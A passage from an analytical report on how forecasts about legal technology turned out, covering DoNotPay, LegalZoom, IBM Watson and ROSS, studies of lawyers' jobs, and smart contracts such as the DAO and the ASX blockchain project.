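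People used the tribunal because the law required them to, and that requirement also led to its main legal fight. In 2019 the province gave it power over many car-accident injury claims, and trial lawyers, who earned fees from those claims, challenged the law. They won in 2021 but lost on appeal in 2022. They had not brought a similar challenge over claims under C$5,000, where most people had no lawyer.

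### DoNotPay

Joshua Browder started DoNotPay in 2015, as a teenager, to help drivers contest parking tickets. The user answered a chatbot's questions, and the program produced a letter of appeal. By mid-2016 Browder claimed that 160,000 of 250,000 appeals in London and New York had succeeded, but nobody compared this 64% success rate with the rate for drivers who wrote their own letters.

DoNotPay later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 Browder announced that a defendant would wear an earpiece in court the next month and fight a speeding ticket by repeating the output of the company's AI. He also offered $1 million to any lawyer who would argue a US Supreme Court case the same way. Within weeks he called off the test, saying state bar officials had threatened prosecution and possibly jail.

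The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, brought a complaint against DoNotPay in September 2024. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one, and had employed no lawyers to check its legal features. It also alleged that DoNotPay had falsely claimed its service could check a small business's website for legal violations from an email address alone. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

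The bar's threats prevented a public test, and the regulator then penalised DoNotPay for having no tests. Browder could not fairly blame the threats for the penalty, because no rule stopped the company from paying a few lawyers to grade its documents in private. That would also have been much more informative than a test on one speeding ticket.

Because of that, nobody knows how good the service was. The FTC challenged DoNotPay's advertising and did not measure how often its documents were wrong. The law firm MillerKing had also sued the company for practising law without a licence, but a federal court in Illinois dismissed the suit in 2023 because the firm, which could not identify any lost clients, had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it.

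### Why working software was not enough

DoNotPay is a poor test of what holds back good software because its quality is unknown, and LegalZoom is a better one. Computers can easily fill in templates, and *Can software practice law?* (Parloff, 2011) compared LegalZoom to TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to do their own taxes. But LegalZoom has not made lawyers unnecessary for most of its customers' problems.

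Finding customers is expensive. In the second quarter of 2026, LegalZoom (2026) spent $78.8 million on sales and marketing, or 38% of its revenue, and $20.0 million on technology. Most people need a will or company papers only once or twice in their lives, so the company must constantly find new buyers, whereas a law firm that learns predictive coding can use it in every large case. Many of those buyers used to come through search engines, but in August LegalZoom reported that fewer were doing so as people took more of their questions to AI chatbots. It formed 5% fewer businesses than a year earlier, lowered its revenue forecast and cut 13% of its staff. By 5 November its shares were at $6.00, according to FinancialContent's *Why LegalZoom (LZ) shares are trading lower today* (2026).

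Customers also seem to want a person involved. LegalZoom, the best-known company offering to replace the lawyer's office, now makes much of its money by selling access to lawyers. It has its own law firm and a network of independent lawyers, and Subscription Insider (2026) found that plans with human support bring in most of its subscription revenue. The number of subscriptions fell by 3% over the year, while subscription revenue rose by 11%. Some of that rise came from higher prices, and the company has been promoting the human-supported plans since late 2024, so the rise doesn't only reflect what customers prefer.

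The effect of unauthorised practice rules is harder to isolate. England provides a rough comparison, because anyone there may write wills for payment, yet solicitors still write most of them. This suggests that abolishing the American rules would not by itself move most people to software, though it would let companies like LegalZoom offer advice along with their forms.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
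|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis and Pearce, 2014 | Practice rules will not stop machines from serving consumers | None | Use | LegalZoom's revenue grew almost fivefold from 2011 to 2025 | Held for documents; advice remained restricted |
| McGinnis and Pearce, 2014 | Computers draft most business documents | 2024 to 2029 | Task change | Share of documents with a machine-written first draft | Cannot be scored yet |
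| McGinnis and Pearce, 2014 | Lawyers doing routine work lose out | None | Prices and jobs | Earnings of lawyers who write wills and simple contracts | Cannot be scored: total lawyers' jobs rose, but no count separates routine work |
| McGinnis, 2014 | Software soon brings people legal help they could not afford | "Soon" | Use and prices | Millions bought online forms, but the share of adults with a will did not rise | Held in part |
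| Browder, 2023 | AI will argue a traffic case through an earpiece | February 2023 | Use | Browder cancelled the test | Failed |
| DoNotPay, until 2024 | Its service can stand in for a human lawyer | None | Capability | Lawyers' grading of its documents | Cannot be scored: the company never tested it |

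## IBM Watson, ROSS and the job forecasts of the 2010s

While DoNotPay was contesting parking tickets, IBM and a start-up called ROSS Intelligence were offering law firms a machine that could do an associate's research. Economists and consultants were also estimating how much legal work such machines could take over. Employment figures up to 2022 provide a first check on those estimates.

### From a quiz show to the law library

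In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, beat two former champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* IBM's general counsel, Robert Weber, wrote in *The National Law Journal* that month that the technology could become a "digital associate". He was "pretty sure" it would do well in the multistate bar exam, the multiple-choice test that most American states set for new lawyers. In 2013 the law professor Josh Blackman expected that AI would soon reduce answering a legal question "to the simplicity of performing a search" (quoted in Remus and Levy, *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, 2017).

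In a 2015 survey of law firm leaders by the consultancy Altman Weil, 35% could envision a legal version of Watson replacing first-year associates within five to ten years, and 47% could envision it replacing paralegals. Only 20% thought that computers would never replace human practitioners, down from 46% in 2011.

Hardly any firm was using Watson, though. Ron Friedmann could name no large firm that had deployed it in 2015. He wrote on Prism Legal that he had found only three uses of it in law, even after going to IBM's Watson conference in Brooklyn that May. He thought the main obstacle was the large amount of time and content the system needed before it could answer anything.

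### How ROSS answered a question

ROSS was the best-known attempt to bring Watson to law. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto entered an IBM contest with the idea and then founded the company. On its website, the company promised lawyers a "Super Intelligent Attorney".

Remus and Levy outline how a system of this kind handled a question such as "When can a debtor reject a collective bargaining agreement?"

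1. The software worked out what the question was about, here a debtor, a union contract and its rejection.
2. It searched its database for passages that might contain the answer.
3. It gave each passage a probability of being the best answer and displayed the highest-ranked ones.

The software matched questions with passages by inferring a word's meaning from the words that often appear near it. If "automobile" and "vehicle" both tend to appear near "safety" and "braking", they probably mean much the same thing. A lawyer could therefore find a decision even if the judge had used different words from the lawyer's, which was not possible with the early Lexis.

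The software had to learn each area of law separately, and ROSS began with bankruptcy law. Experts split legal documents into passages and attached practice questions to each, worded in several ways. When the software chose the wrong passage, the training process adjusted its weights. Once it was in use, senior lawyers had to keep correcting it, because junior ones might not notice its mistakes. Like the expert systems of the 1980s, it needed specialists to prepare it in advance, although they now supplied examples instead of rules.

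In May 2016, a few months after Friedmann's article, the American firm BakerHostetler announced that it had licensed ROSS for its bankruptcy practice of about 50 lawyers. Other firms followed, some of them switching from Westlaw, but it is unknown how many lawyers used ROSS regularly. The best evidence of what ROSS could do is a 2017 test by Blue Hill Research, in which 16 researchers answered seven bankruptcy questions. Those using ROSS took about 30% less time than those using keyword searches. However, the company that made ROSS commissioned the test, and 16 people are too few to support firm conclusions.

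Even a perfect research tool would have saved large firms little billed time. In the invoices that Remus and Levy studied, legal research made up 0.5% of hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, and 1.6% for associates in their first two years. The true share was higher, because clients dislike paying for research and firms sometimes bill it under another heading. ROSS also advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, so it did not offer to make research much cheaper.

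### The copyright case

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in May 2020. That December, ROSS announced that it would shut its service at the end of January 2021 because the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. This is plausible, since a young company facing a large copyright claim would struggle to find investors. But ROSS also had reason to blame its opponent, and nobody can say whether it would have survived without the suit.

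The case is about the headnotes that West's editors write for court decisions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the federal appeals court's opinion, describes how ROSS used them. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, because the search engine returned only passages from the decisions, which are free of copyright.

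In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, mostly left the dispute for a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025 and held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He also rejected its defence of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. According to Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, no US court had previously decided how fair use applies to AI training data.

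The appeals court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, aiming to compete directly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of "merger", the principle that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, since West tells its editors to generally follow the court's language.

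ROSS has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. The ruling covers only part of the dispute, so the case could continue in the lower court even if the full court refuses to rehear it. The ruling may also settle little about today's chatbots, because ROSS's software wrote no new text.

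ROSS faced an obstacle that makers of predictive coding had not. Court decisions are public, but the editorial notes that were a convenient source of training questions belonged to ROSS's main competitor.

### Percentages for whole occupations

The most quoted forecast of the decade was *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. It estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. The estimates were 3.5% for lawyers, 94% for paralegals and 98% for legal secretaries.

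Frey and Osborne's method resembled predictive coding. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical program to find how those labels related to nine job requirements in a US government database, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and to score all the occupations from that pattern. The scores depend on the 70 judgements and describe what computers might be able to do within "perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne did not forecast how many jobs would disappear.

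Treating each occupation as a single unit also exaggerates the difference between lawyers and paralegals, who share many tasks. If software sorts the documents, a paralegal can spend more time interviewing witnesses and keep the same job title. In a 2016 study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz and two colleagues looked at the tasks individual workers did. They estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States.

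Deloitte applied the occupation-based approach to British law in 2016 and estimated that 114,000 legal jobs, or 39% of the total, had a high chance of being automated over the next 20 years. Headlines generally left out the report's other finding, that technology had already helped to eliminate about 31,000 jobs in the sector while about 80,000 new ones had appeared, most of them better paid.

The McKinsey Global Institute divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and judged which of them existing technology could perform. It estimated that 23% of lawyers' work could be automated, a figure *The New York Times* reported in March 2017. The estimate covered only technical capability, and McKinsey expected adoption to take decades.

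### How Remus and Levy reached 13%

Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, had better data on lawyers than any of these forecasters. They wanted to test the claim in the 2011 *New York Times* article that software was replacing armies of lawyers. Sky Analytics, a company that checks law firms' bills for corporate clients, gave them invoices from 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices totaled $2.31 billion. Lawyers had marked each piece of work with one of 114 standard codes, which Remus and Levy combined into 13 tasks.

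They interviewed software developers and lawyers, then judged whether existing and near-term software would have a strong, moderate or light effect on the hours spent on each task. They then assumed a percentage cut in hours for each group of tasks. The calculation for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers is short.

| Effect | Main tasks | Share of hours | Assumed cut | Hours saved, as share of all hours |
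|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review in discovery | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting contracts, due diligence, research | 39.0% | 19% | 7.4% |
| Light | Court work, legal writing, investigating facts, advising clients, negotiation | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Total | | 99.1% | | 13.7% |

Remus and Levy report the total as 13%. They expected firms to take about five years to adopt the software, which would cut the hours needed by 2.5% a year. That is less dramatic than the headlines, but they called it impressive because output per hour across American business had been growing by a little under 1.5% a year.

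The percentage cuts are the weakest part of the estimate. Remus and Levy deliberately set the 85% high to avoid understating the effect of predictive coding. The 19% comes from a bank that replaced paper cheques with digital images and reorganised the work. Its department handling problem cheques went from 650 employees to 470, a fall of 28%, and Remus and Levy credited two-thirds of that to the images. The 5% comes from a study of electronic medical records and doctors' productivity. More than half of the 13.7% therefore rests on an analogy between legal analysis and handling problem cheques. If the tasks in the light group had also lost 19% of their hours, the total would have been about 21%.

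The calculation also depends on the strong assumptions that none of these technologies had affected employment before the period of the data and that the amount of legal work stays the same. Remus and Levy considered constant demand realistic for the years after the financial crisis, when billings at large firms had barely grown, but not for the long run. They cite estimates that more than three-quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet, so cheaper services could bring in new clients.

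Remus and Levy also warned that the invoices exclude contract lawyers and lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession, and that lawyers have a lot of freedom in choosing codes. They conceded that their reasoning was linear and might underestimate a radical innovation, and that some readers might find the calculation unhelpful. Others repeated the number more often than these warnings, although ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?*, which covered an earlier version of the paper, called the number a "ballpark estimate" and mentioned the five years.

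The billing data also cast doubt on the idea that Watson would replace first-year associates. In large firms, lawyers in their first two years spent 8.5% of their billed time on document review and 13.9% on investigating facts, which mostly means talking to people. Applying the same cuts to each rank would save these juniors about 17% of their time and partners 12%, which is not enough to make juniors unnecessary.

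### Lawyers' and paralegals' jobs from 2011 to 2022

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers every year, counted about 571,000 lawyers on payrolls in May 2011 and 707,000 in May 2022, a rise of 24%. Paralegal jobs grew by more than a third, from about 250,000 to about 345,000, while all jobs in the survey grew by about 15%. But the number of legal secretaries fell by roughly a quarter.

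Frey and Osborne had given paralegals and legal secretaries nearly the same high probability of automation, yet the number of paralegals grew quickly while the number of legal secretaries fell. Their estimates were thus a poor guide to employment, at least over nine years.

The growth in lawyers' jobs looks smaller on other measures. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, so a lawyer who gives up a solo practice for a salary counts as a new job. The bureau's broader count, which includes the self-employed, rose only about 13% between 2010 and 2022. Starting in 2011 also makes the growth look larger, because legal employment was still recovering from the financial crisis. The 250 largest American firms had laid off more than 5,000 lawyers in 2009.

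The number of solicitors with practising certificates in England and Wales also rose, from about 122,000 in 2011 to more than 150,000 in 2022, according to the Law Society. Deloitte's estimate for paralegals cannot be tested this way because there is no consistent official series. Anyone in Britain may use the title, and the Office for National Statistics puts paralegals in a wider group of legal associate professionals, whose definition it changed during the period.

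None of these counts shows what would have happened without the software, which economists call the *counterfactual*. Firms might have hired 50,000 more lawyers to read every document by hand, or they might have hired fewer because discovery would have cost more and clients would have brought fewer lawsuits.

Payroll jobs for lawyers rose by about 12% between 2017 and 2022. If software had also cut the hours needed for each piece of work by 13% in those five years, the amount of legal work would have had to grow by about 30%, assuming that lawyers' hours did not change. Demand had been almost flat when Remus and Levy wrote, so such growth is hard to believe. Lawyers probably adopted the tools more slowly than assumed in the calculation, as they did with predictive coding.

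A better test would be to track the same firms' invoices over time and see whether lawyers spent fewer hours per case on document review after their firm bought the software, and what they did instead. Remus and Levy could not do this because Sky Analytics' customers changed from year to year.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
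| Weber, IBM, 2011 | Watson would do well in the multistate bar exam | None | Capability | Watson's score on the exam | Cannot be scored: IBM published no score |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers could probably do paralegals' jobs (94%) but not lawyers' (3.5%) | About 2023 to 2033 | Capability | Tests on whole jobs; paralegals' employment rose by over a third by 2022 | Cannot be scored yet |
| 35% of law firm leaders, 2015 | A legal Watson could replace first-year associates | 2020 to 2025 | Jobs | Large firms still hired first-year associates in 2025 | Failed |
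| Friedmann, 2016 | Enthusiasm for legal Watson exceeds its real use | None | Use | A few firms took up ROSS, which closed in 2021 | Held |
| Deloitte, 2016 | 114,000 British legal jobs are likely to be automated | About 2036 | Jobs | Solicitors' numbers rose to 2022; no consistent series for paralegals | Cannot be scored yet |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Existing technology could automate 23% of lawyers' work | None | Capability | Share of tasks software could do in 2017 | Cannot be scored: nobody measured it |
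| Remus and Levy, 2017 | Predictions of imminent, widespread displacement are premature | About 2027 | Jobs | Lawyers' payroll jobs rose by about 12% from 2017 to 2022 | Held to 2022 |
| Remus and Levy, 2017 | Software cuts large firms' hours by 13% if the amount of work is constant | About 2022 | Task change | Hours per piece of work | Cannot be scored: no such measure exists |

### The limits that have fallen

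Remus and Levy were right about jobs up to 2022, but several of their reasons no longer hold. They thought computers could automate a task only if it had an underlying structure, and that software would struggle with anything very different from its training examples. They said computers could not write the analysis section of a legal brief, and that a lawyer's use of precedent was "currently impossible" to model because the same case can support opposite positions. Large language models now write such analysis and can argue either side from the same decision.

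Remus and Levy also expected lawyers to keep deciding what to search for, since research software could carry out a search but not design one. Today's AI agents plan a series of searches and change the plan as results come in. In due diligence, the study of a company before a deal, Remus and Levy thought software would miss any problem that nobody had anticipated. A language model can be told to look for anything unusual, although it may not find such problems reliably.

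Other limits that Remus and Levy described have held up better. They doubted that software could win a frightened defendant's trust, or read a witness's face and change the questions accordingly. They also pointed out that rules against unauthorised practice are strictest in the courtroom, and better software does not change those rules.

Remus and Levy hedged nearly all these judgements with phrases such as "at least for now", and said they were looking about a decade ahead. ChatGPT appeared five years later. They defended linear forecasting by arguing that people who predict radical innovation should explain their reasoning instead of invoking ever faster computers. That is a fair demand, and few enthusiasts for legal AI could have met it in 2017. But it leaves a forecaster unprepared for a breakthrough that nobody can yet explain. Remus and Levy mentioned in a footnote that language models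 built on neural networks were already replacing the older text-matching method they described, but they concentrated on the older method because its logic was easier to follow.

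## Smart contracts and blockchain

ROSS and Watson were supposed to help lawyers with legal research. Smart contracts, which became fashionable in the same years, threatened lawyers' income more directly, because an agreement that executes automatically might never need a lawyer to enforce it.

A *smart contract* is a program on a *blockchain* that carries out agreed steps, such as a payment, when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers and designed to make past entries very hard to alter. In *Smart contracts*, an article for the Canadian Bar Association, Macaulay (2018) traces the idea to Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar who in 1994 described "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The first blockchain came into use 15 years later with the digital currency bitcoin, and from 2015 the Ethereum network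 let anyone publish programs on a blockchain.

### How a deposit releases itself

Suppose a café orders chairs from a seller it does not know. The seller wants a $2,000 deposit before shipping, but the café does not want to pay in advance. A lawyer, a bank or a smart contract could hold the money.

1. The two sides agree on a rule. If the courier records delivery by 30 June, the seller gets the $2,000. Otherwise the café gets it back.
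2. A programmer writes the rule as code and publishes it on the blockchain, where it has its own address, much like a bank account.
3. The café sends $2,000 in digital currency to that address. Neither side can now spend it.
4. When the chairs arrive, the courier's system sends the program a message signed with a digital key that only the courier holds.
5. The computers that keep the blockchain run the program, which checks the key and the date and moves the money to the seller.
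6. If 30 June passes without a message, the café can ask the program for its refund.

The rule in step 1 is the same kind of if-then statement that the nationality program applied to Peter. But a smart contract moves the money itself, so a mistake in the rule or the facts has immediate consequences, whereas an expert system only displays an answer, which a lawyer can reject.

### Facts, vague words and mistakes

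The program cannot check the chairs itself, so it needs an outside source of information, which programmers call an *oracle*. The café's oracle is the courier, who knows that a parcel arrived but not whether it held the right chairs, undamaged. Gary Ross, a corporate lawyer writing in Above the Law in October 2017, pointed out that somebody still has to look inside the box. The café and the seller could appoint an inspector, but they would have to trust the inspector, and they would want a written agreement about who pays if the inspector makes a mistake. Ross also borrowed an example from the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine. A perfect blockchain record of aluminium in a warehouse is little use to a bank if the owner has smuggled the metal out.

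Enthusiasts tended to assume this problem away. *Hello, Blockchain… Goodbye, Lawyers?* (2016), a post from the cable industry's research body, CableLabs, describes a smart contract that sells a used car in an instant. The contract checks the buyer's funds, the title, any debts secured on the car, the mileage and a mechanic's approval. That works only if the government keeps car titles on the blockchain, lenders record their claims there and the mechanic is honest.

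Many contracts also contain open-textured terms, as the British Nationality Act does with "good character". Thomas (2018), in *Get smart*, a column for the Law Gazette, wrote that lawyers are "smitten with the word 'reasonable'" and use such terms on purpose, because they let a deal adapt as circumstances change. If a port strike delays the chairs by two days, a contract requiring delivery "as soon as reasonably practicable" probably excuses the seller, but the program would refund the deposit. The parties could write in an exception for strikes, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

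The program also offers no remedy when something goes wrong. If the chairs arrive broken after the program has paid out the deposit, the café has to sue to get its money back. A more serious problem is that the code itself may be wrong.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund that ran as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. Investors bought tokens, which let them vote on the projects the fund would support. Between 30 April and 28 May 2016 they paid about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. By late May people were worried about weaknesses in the code.

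On 17 June someone exploited one of them. Investors could leave the fund and take out their share of the money, but the program sent the payment before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. The thief collected the payment with another program, which immediately requested it again. The recorded balance had not changed, so the fund kept paying. The thief diverted 3.6 million ether this way, worth $50 million according to Thomas and nearly a third of the fund's total.

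The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. Taken literally, they made it hard to call this a theft, since the program had done what its code told it to do. Most people in the Ethereum community took the more natural view that investors had never agreed to have their money diverted. The fund's rules kept the money out of the thief's reach for several weeks. In July most of the community adopted a software change, called a *hard fork*, that moved the ether to a recovery address. LexBlog notes that investors who accepted the fork could exchange their tokens without losing any of the ether they had put in. A minority refused the fork on principle and kept the old record going as a separate currency.

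So people overruled the code, as a court might have done, but without a hearing or a rule for when to do it again. They did it because the sum was enormous and the network was young, and nobody would rewrite Ethereum's history to recover a small business's deposit.

### The Law Commission's answer

In November 2021, the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*. It concluded that existing law could handle these contracts without new legislation, though judges might have to develop a few principles step by step.

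One of these principles concerns what code means. *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) explains that the commission preferred to ask what a person who understands code, a "reasonable coder", would take it to mean. A court could instead ask what the code means to a computer, but then the code would always mean whatever it did, however absurd. Suppose the café's programmer mixed up two symbols, so that the program paid the seller only if the chairs came late. An expert could explain to the judge what the program did and what a coder who knew about the deal would have understood its purpose to be.

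Correcting the mistake is harder, because a judge can order someone to amend a paper contract but not a blockchain. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) reports the commission's suggestion that the court could order the parties to publish a second program that cancels the effect of the first. That assumes the court can find them, which is not certain on a network that people can use anonymously.

The commission also advised the parties to state in words who bears the risk of faulty code, and how any written terms relate to the coded ones. Following this advice takes more drafting than an ordinary contract needs, at least until standard clauses exist. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the commission thought commercial contracts were unlikely to be written entirely in code because they are too complex.

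### What people predicted

Blockgeeks' online beginner's guide *What Are Smart Contracts?* (2016) predicted that "Smart Contracts Will Replace Lawyers." CableLabs was more careful in April of that year. It thought smart contracts would reduce the need for litigators because there would be fewer unpaid bills to fight over, and might bring the world "one step closer to eliminating or reducing the need for lawyers". But it conceded that the technology best suits simple deals, for which most people would not have hired a lawyer anyway.

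In February 2018 Usman Sheikh, who ran the blockchain group at the Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, told Macaulay that blockchain would "change the fabric of our society" and could have a revolutionary effect on lawyers. Like many of the forecasters who expected the most from blockchain, Sheikh had a professional stake in it.

Many people doubted such predictions at the time. Ross wrote that smart contracts would not replace lawyers, "not in any substantive way", because they suit only the simple "if thens" on the first page of a deal's outline. Xavier Beauchamp-Tremblay, head of CanLII, which publishes Canadian law online, told lawyers to learn about the technology but not to "fear for your income tomorrow". Thomas expected smart contracts to become widely accepted, especially for cross-border and high-frequency financial transactions, and to take over some of lawyers' work without replacing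 them.

### The consortium and the pilots

Law firms showed interest in blockchain. In August 2017, IBM Watson Legal, the law firms BakerHostetler and Orrick, and the start-up Integra Ledger founded the Global Legal Blockchain Consortium, as Legal Geek reports. Bob Craig, BakerHostetler's chief information officer, said the technology would "transform the business of law", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Global Legal Blockchain Consortium Forms, Integra Ledger A Key Member*.

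The consortium had more than 75 members a year later and more than 150 by November 2018, when it was adding about ten a month. Artificial Lawyer's *Global Legal Blockchain Consortium Adds Pinsents, Bakers, K&L, Goodwin* (2018) took the growth as a sign of real interest among lawyers but warned that membership did not guarantee adoption. ABA TECHSHOW's *Integra Ledger*, an undated speaker biography, puts membership at more than 300.

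The consortium's members produced mostly demonstrations. *Show-and-Tell (Blockchain Edition)* (Green, 2018) describes those at its first annual meeting. Integra and Thomson Reuters took a finished lease and calculated a *hash*, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. They stored the hash on a blockchain so that either party could later check its copy of the lease against it. Another company recorded the time and place of each attempt to deliver court papers. OpenLaw, a start-up founded in 2017, showed a job offer letter that withheld an employee's tax minute by minute.

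As Legaltech Hub's *Integra Ledger* makes clear, Integra's product was a tool for proving that a document had not changed since someone registered it, not a smart contract. Lawyers rarely argue about whether a document has changed, and when they do, the emails and the firm's document system usually settle it.

The pilots at individual firms were also small. White & Case tested an Integra system for checking its suppliers, and Legal IT Professionals quoted the firm calling the early results promising. In April 2019 Mishcon de Reya took part in what its backers described as the first fully digital home sale in the UK, and in March 2022 the Danish firm Kromann Reumert used a blockchain to log activity during company takeovers. Both projects appear in *Legal Blockchain*, Artificial Lawyer's index of its stories on the subject. The index lists seven stories between October 2018 and July 2019 but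 only three in the next seven years, although the site filed a few more under a general blockchain heading.

The consortium's own announcements became less frequent at about the same time. Loeb & Loeb joined in October 2019 and was apparently one of the last firms to publicise joining (Loeb & Loeb, 2019). The consortium seems never to have formally disbanded.

Integra survived by narrowing its business. In September 2025 it began registering documents for the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court and is worried about AI-generated forgeries. Artificial Lawyer's *AAA Partners With Legal Blockchain Pioneer Integra* (2025) opened "Just when you thought that blockchain had vanished from legal tech". Convincing fakes may give people a better reason to register documents than they had in 2018. But a hash cannot be used to detect that a document was already forged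 when someone registered it, so the service helps only those who register early.

OpenLaw's founders changed course in 2020 and launched The LAO, an investment fund that let members vote on projects, as the DAO had, but was also an ordinary Delaware company that gave them legal protection. Stanford CodeX's *OpenLaw*, a directory entry from July 2026, still lists the original business as active, but this does not show that lawyers use it.

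Kronblad and Haapio (2018), in *Smart Contracts*, blamed lawyers, not the technology, for the slow adoption of smart contracts. They interviewed 30 people in Swedish law firms, corporate legal departments and software companies. Interviewees described partners who could veto any purchase, firms that lost income when work went faster, and a general reluctance to go first. Kronblad and Haapio still thought the change was "inevitable". Some of their interviewees were talking about software that drafts contracts, however, so the study is about resistance to contract automation in general. The same obstacles slowed predictive coding but did not stop it.

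### Two tests without law firms

Two of the best-known blockchain projects in industries where law partners had no veto also failed, which suggests that lawyers' resistance was not the main obstacle.

ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, has used a system called CHESS since 1994 to record who owns shares and to swap shares for money after each trade. In 2017 it chose Digital Asset, an American company, to replace CHESS with a *distributed ledger*, a type of shared record that includes blockchains. ARN reported a budget of $50 million. The new system was due to start in April 2023.

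On 10 February 2022 ASX told investors that the project was "progressing well". Six weeks later it announced that a delay was very likely, and then asked the consultancy Accenture for an independent review. Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that only 63% of the software had reached testing, and that planned repairs would affect about 45% of the functions already delivered. Much of the unfinished work concerned speed, scale and reliability.

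The design caused some of the trouble. Each transaction had to make a round trip between computers before it was final, which took time. Transactions that changed the same shareholding also conflicted, so some had to wait, which is a serious defect in a stock market. Accenture questioned the purpose of having the computers agree on the record, because ASX was the central operator anyway. A blockchain is most useful where there is no trusted record-keeper, and Australian brokers already had one in ASX.

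ASX stopped work on its blockchain project on 17 November 2022 and wrote off A$245 million to A$255 million. Its spokesman told Euromoney, for *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?*, that most functions were complete but that performance and scale fell short. Yuval Rooz, Digital Asset's chief executive, said the job was very large for a company of its size and that moving old processes onto new technology unchanged can defeat the purpose. He still believed the technology could run the world's three largest share markets. Accenture's findings give him some support, because Accenture rated the code highly and blamed poor coordination between the two companies as well as the design.

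ASX (2026) admitted in June 2026 that the "progressing well" statement was misleading, and a court fined it A$20.5 million, according to the market regulator's announcement, *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (ASIC, 2026). The first part of a replacement, which does not use blockchain, went live that April. The lawsuits continue, and in October a court gave a shareholder interim permission to sue a former director over the project, according to *Federal Court grants ASX shareholder interim leave to sue former director* (Australasian Lawyer, 2026).

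TradeLens, which the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched in 2018, put shipping documents and container movements on a shared blockchain for carriers, ports and customs offices. The companies announced its closure in late November 2022, less than two weeks after ASX stopped work. Maersk said that the platform worked but had not won the industry-wide cooperation it needed to be commercially viable. In *Blockchain's weakest links*, a master's thesis based on interviews, Wafula (2023) also points to cost, governance disputes and a lack of international cooperation. Rival carriers also had reason to hesitate to join a platform that a competitor had helped create.

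TradeLens needed a shared record more than ASX did, because no single body runs world shipping. But a shared record has little value until most of the industry joins, and the technology could not make competitors do so.

### Where smart contracts did spread

Finance is the exception, especially the part that already runs on blockchains. *Stablecoins* are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Smart contracts record the ownership of most stablecoins and carry out their transfers. About $300 billion of stablecoins were in circulation by October 2025. Other smart contracts lend tokens or exchange one for another without a bank or broker. In his chapter *Remedies for Smart Legal Contracts*, Adam Sanitt calls smart contracts "an essential and ubiquitous part" of this financial system.

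Established institutions use related technology too. Rooz pointed to Deutsche Börse's digital securities platform, Broadridge's system for short-term lending against securities, and Goldman Sachs's trading of some bonds. All three are customers of his own company, so the list is better evidence that such systems are in use than that they have replaced the old ones. Asset managers also sell *tokenised* funds, whose shares are tokens on a blockchain, though these are still tiny compared with ordinary funds.

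The café's difficulties explain much of this pattern. When two people exchange tokens, the program needs no courier, because both tokens are on the blockchain and it can check them itself. The terms are amounts and prices, so no one has to interpret a word like "reasonable". The same kinds of difficulties arise when an asset exists outside the blockchain. A stablecoin is worth a dollar only if the issuer holds the reserves and the holder can enforce the promise to redeem it.

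Sceptics underestimated this market. An article in The Conversation from the same period doubted that banks and their customers would soon trust coders with even millions of dollars. It was largely right about banks at first, but other users have trusted smart contracts with far more.

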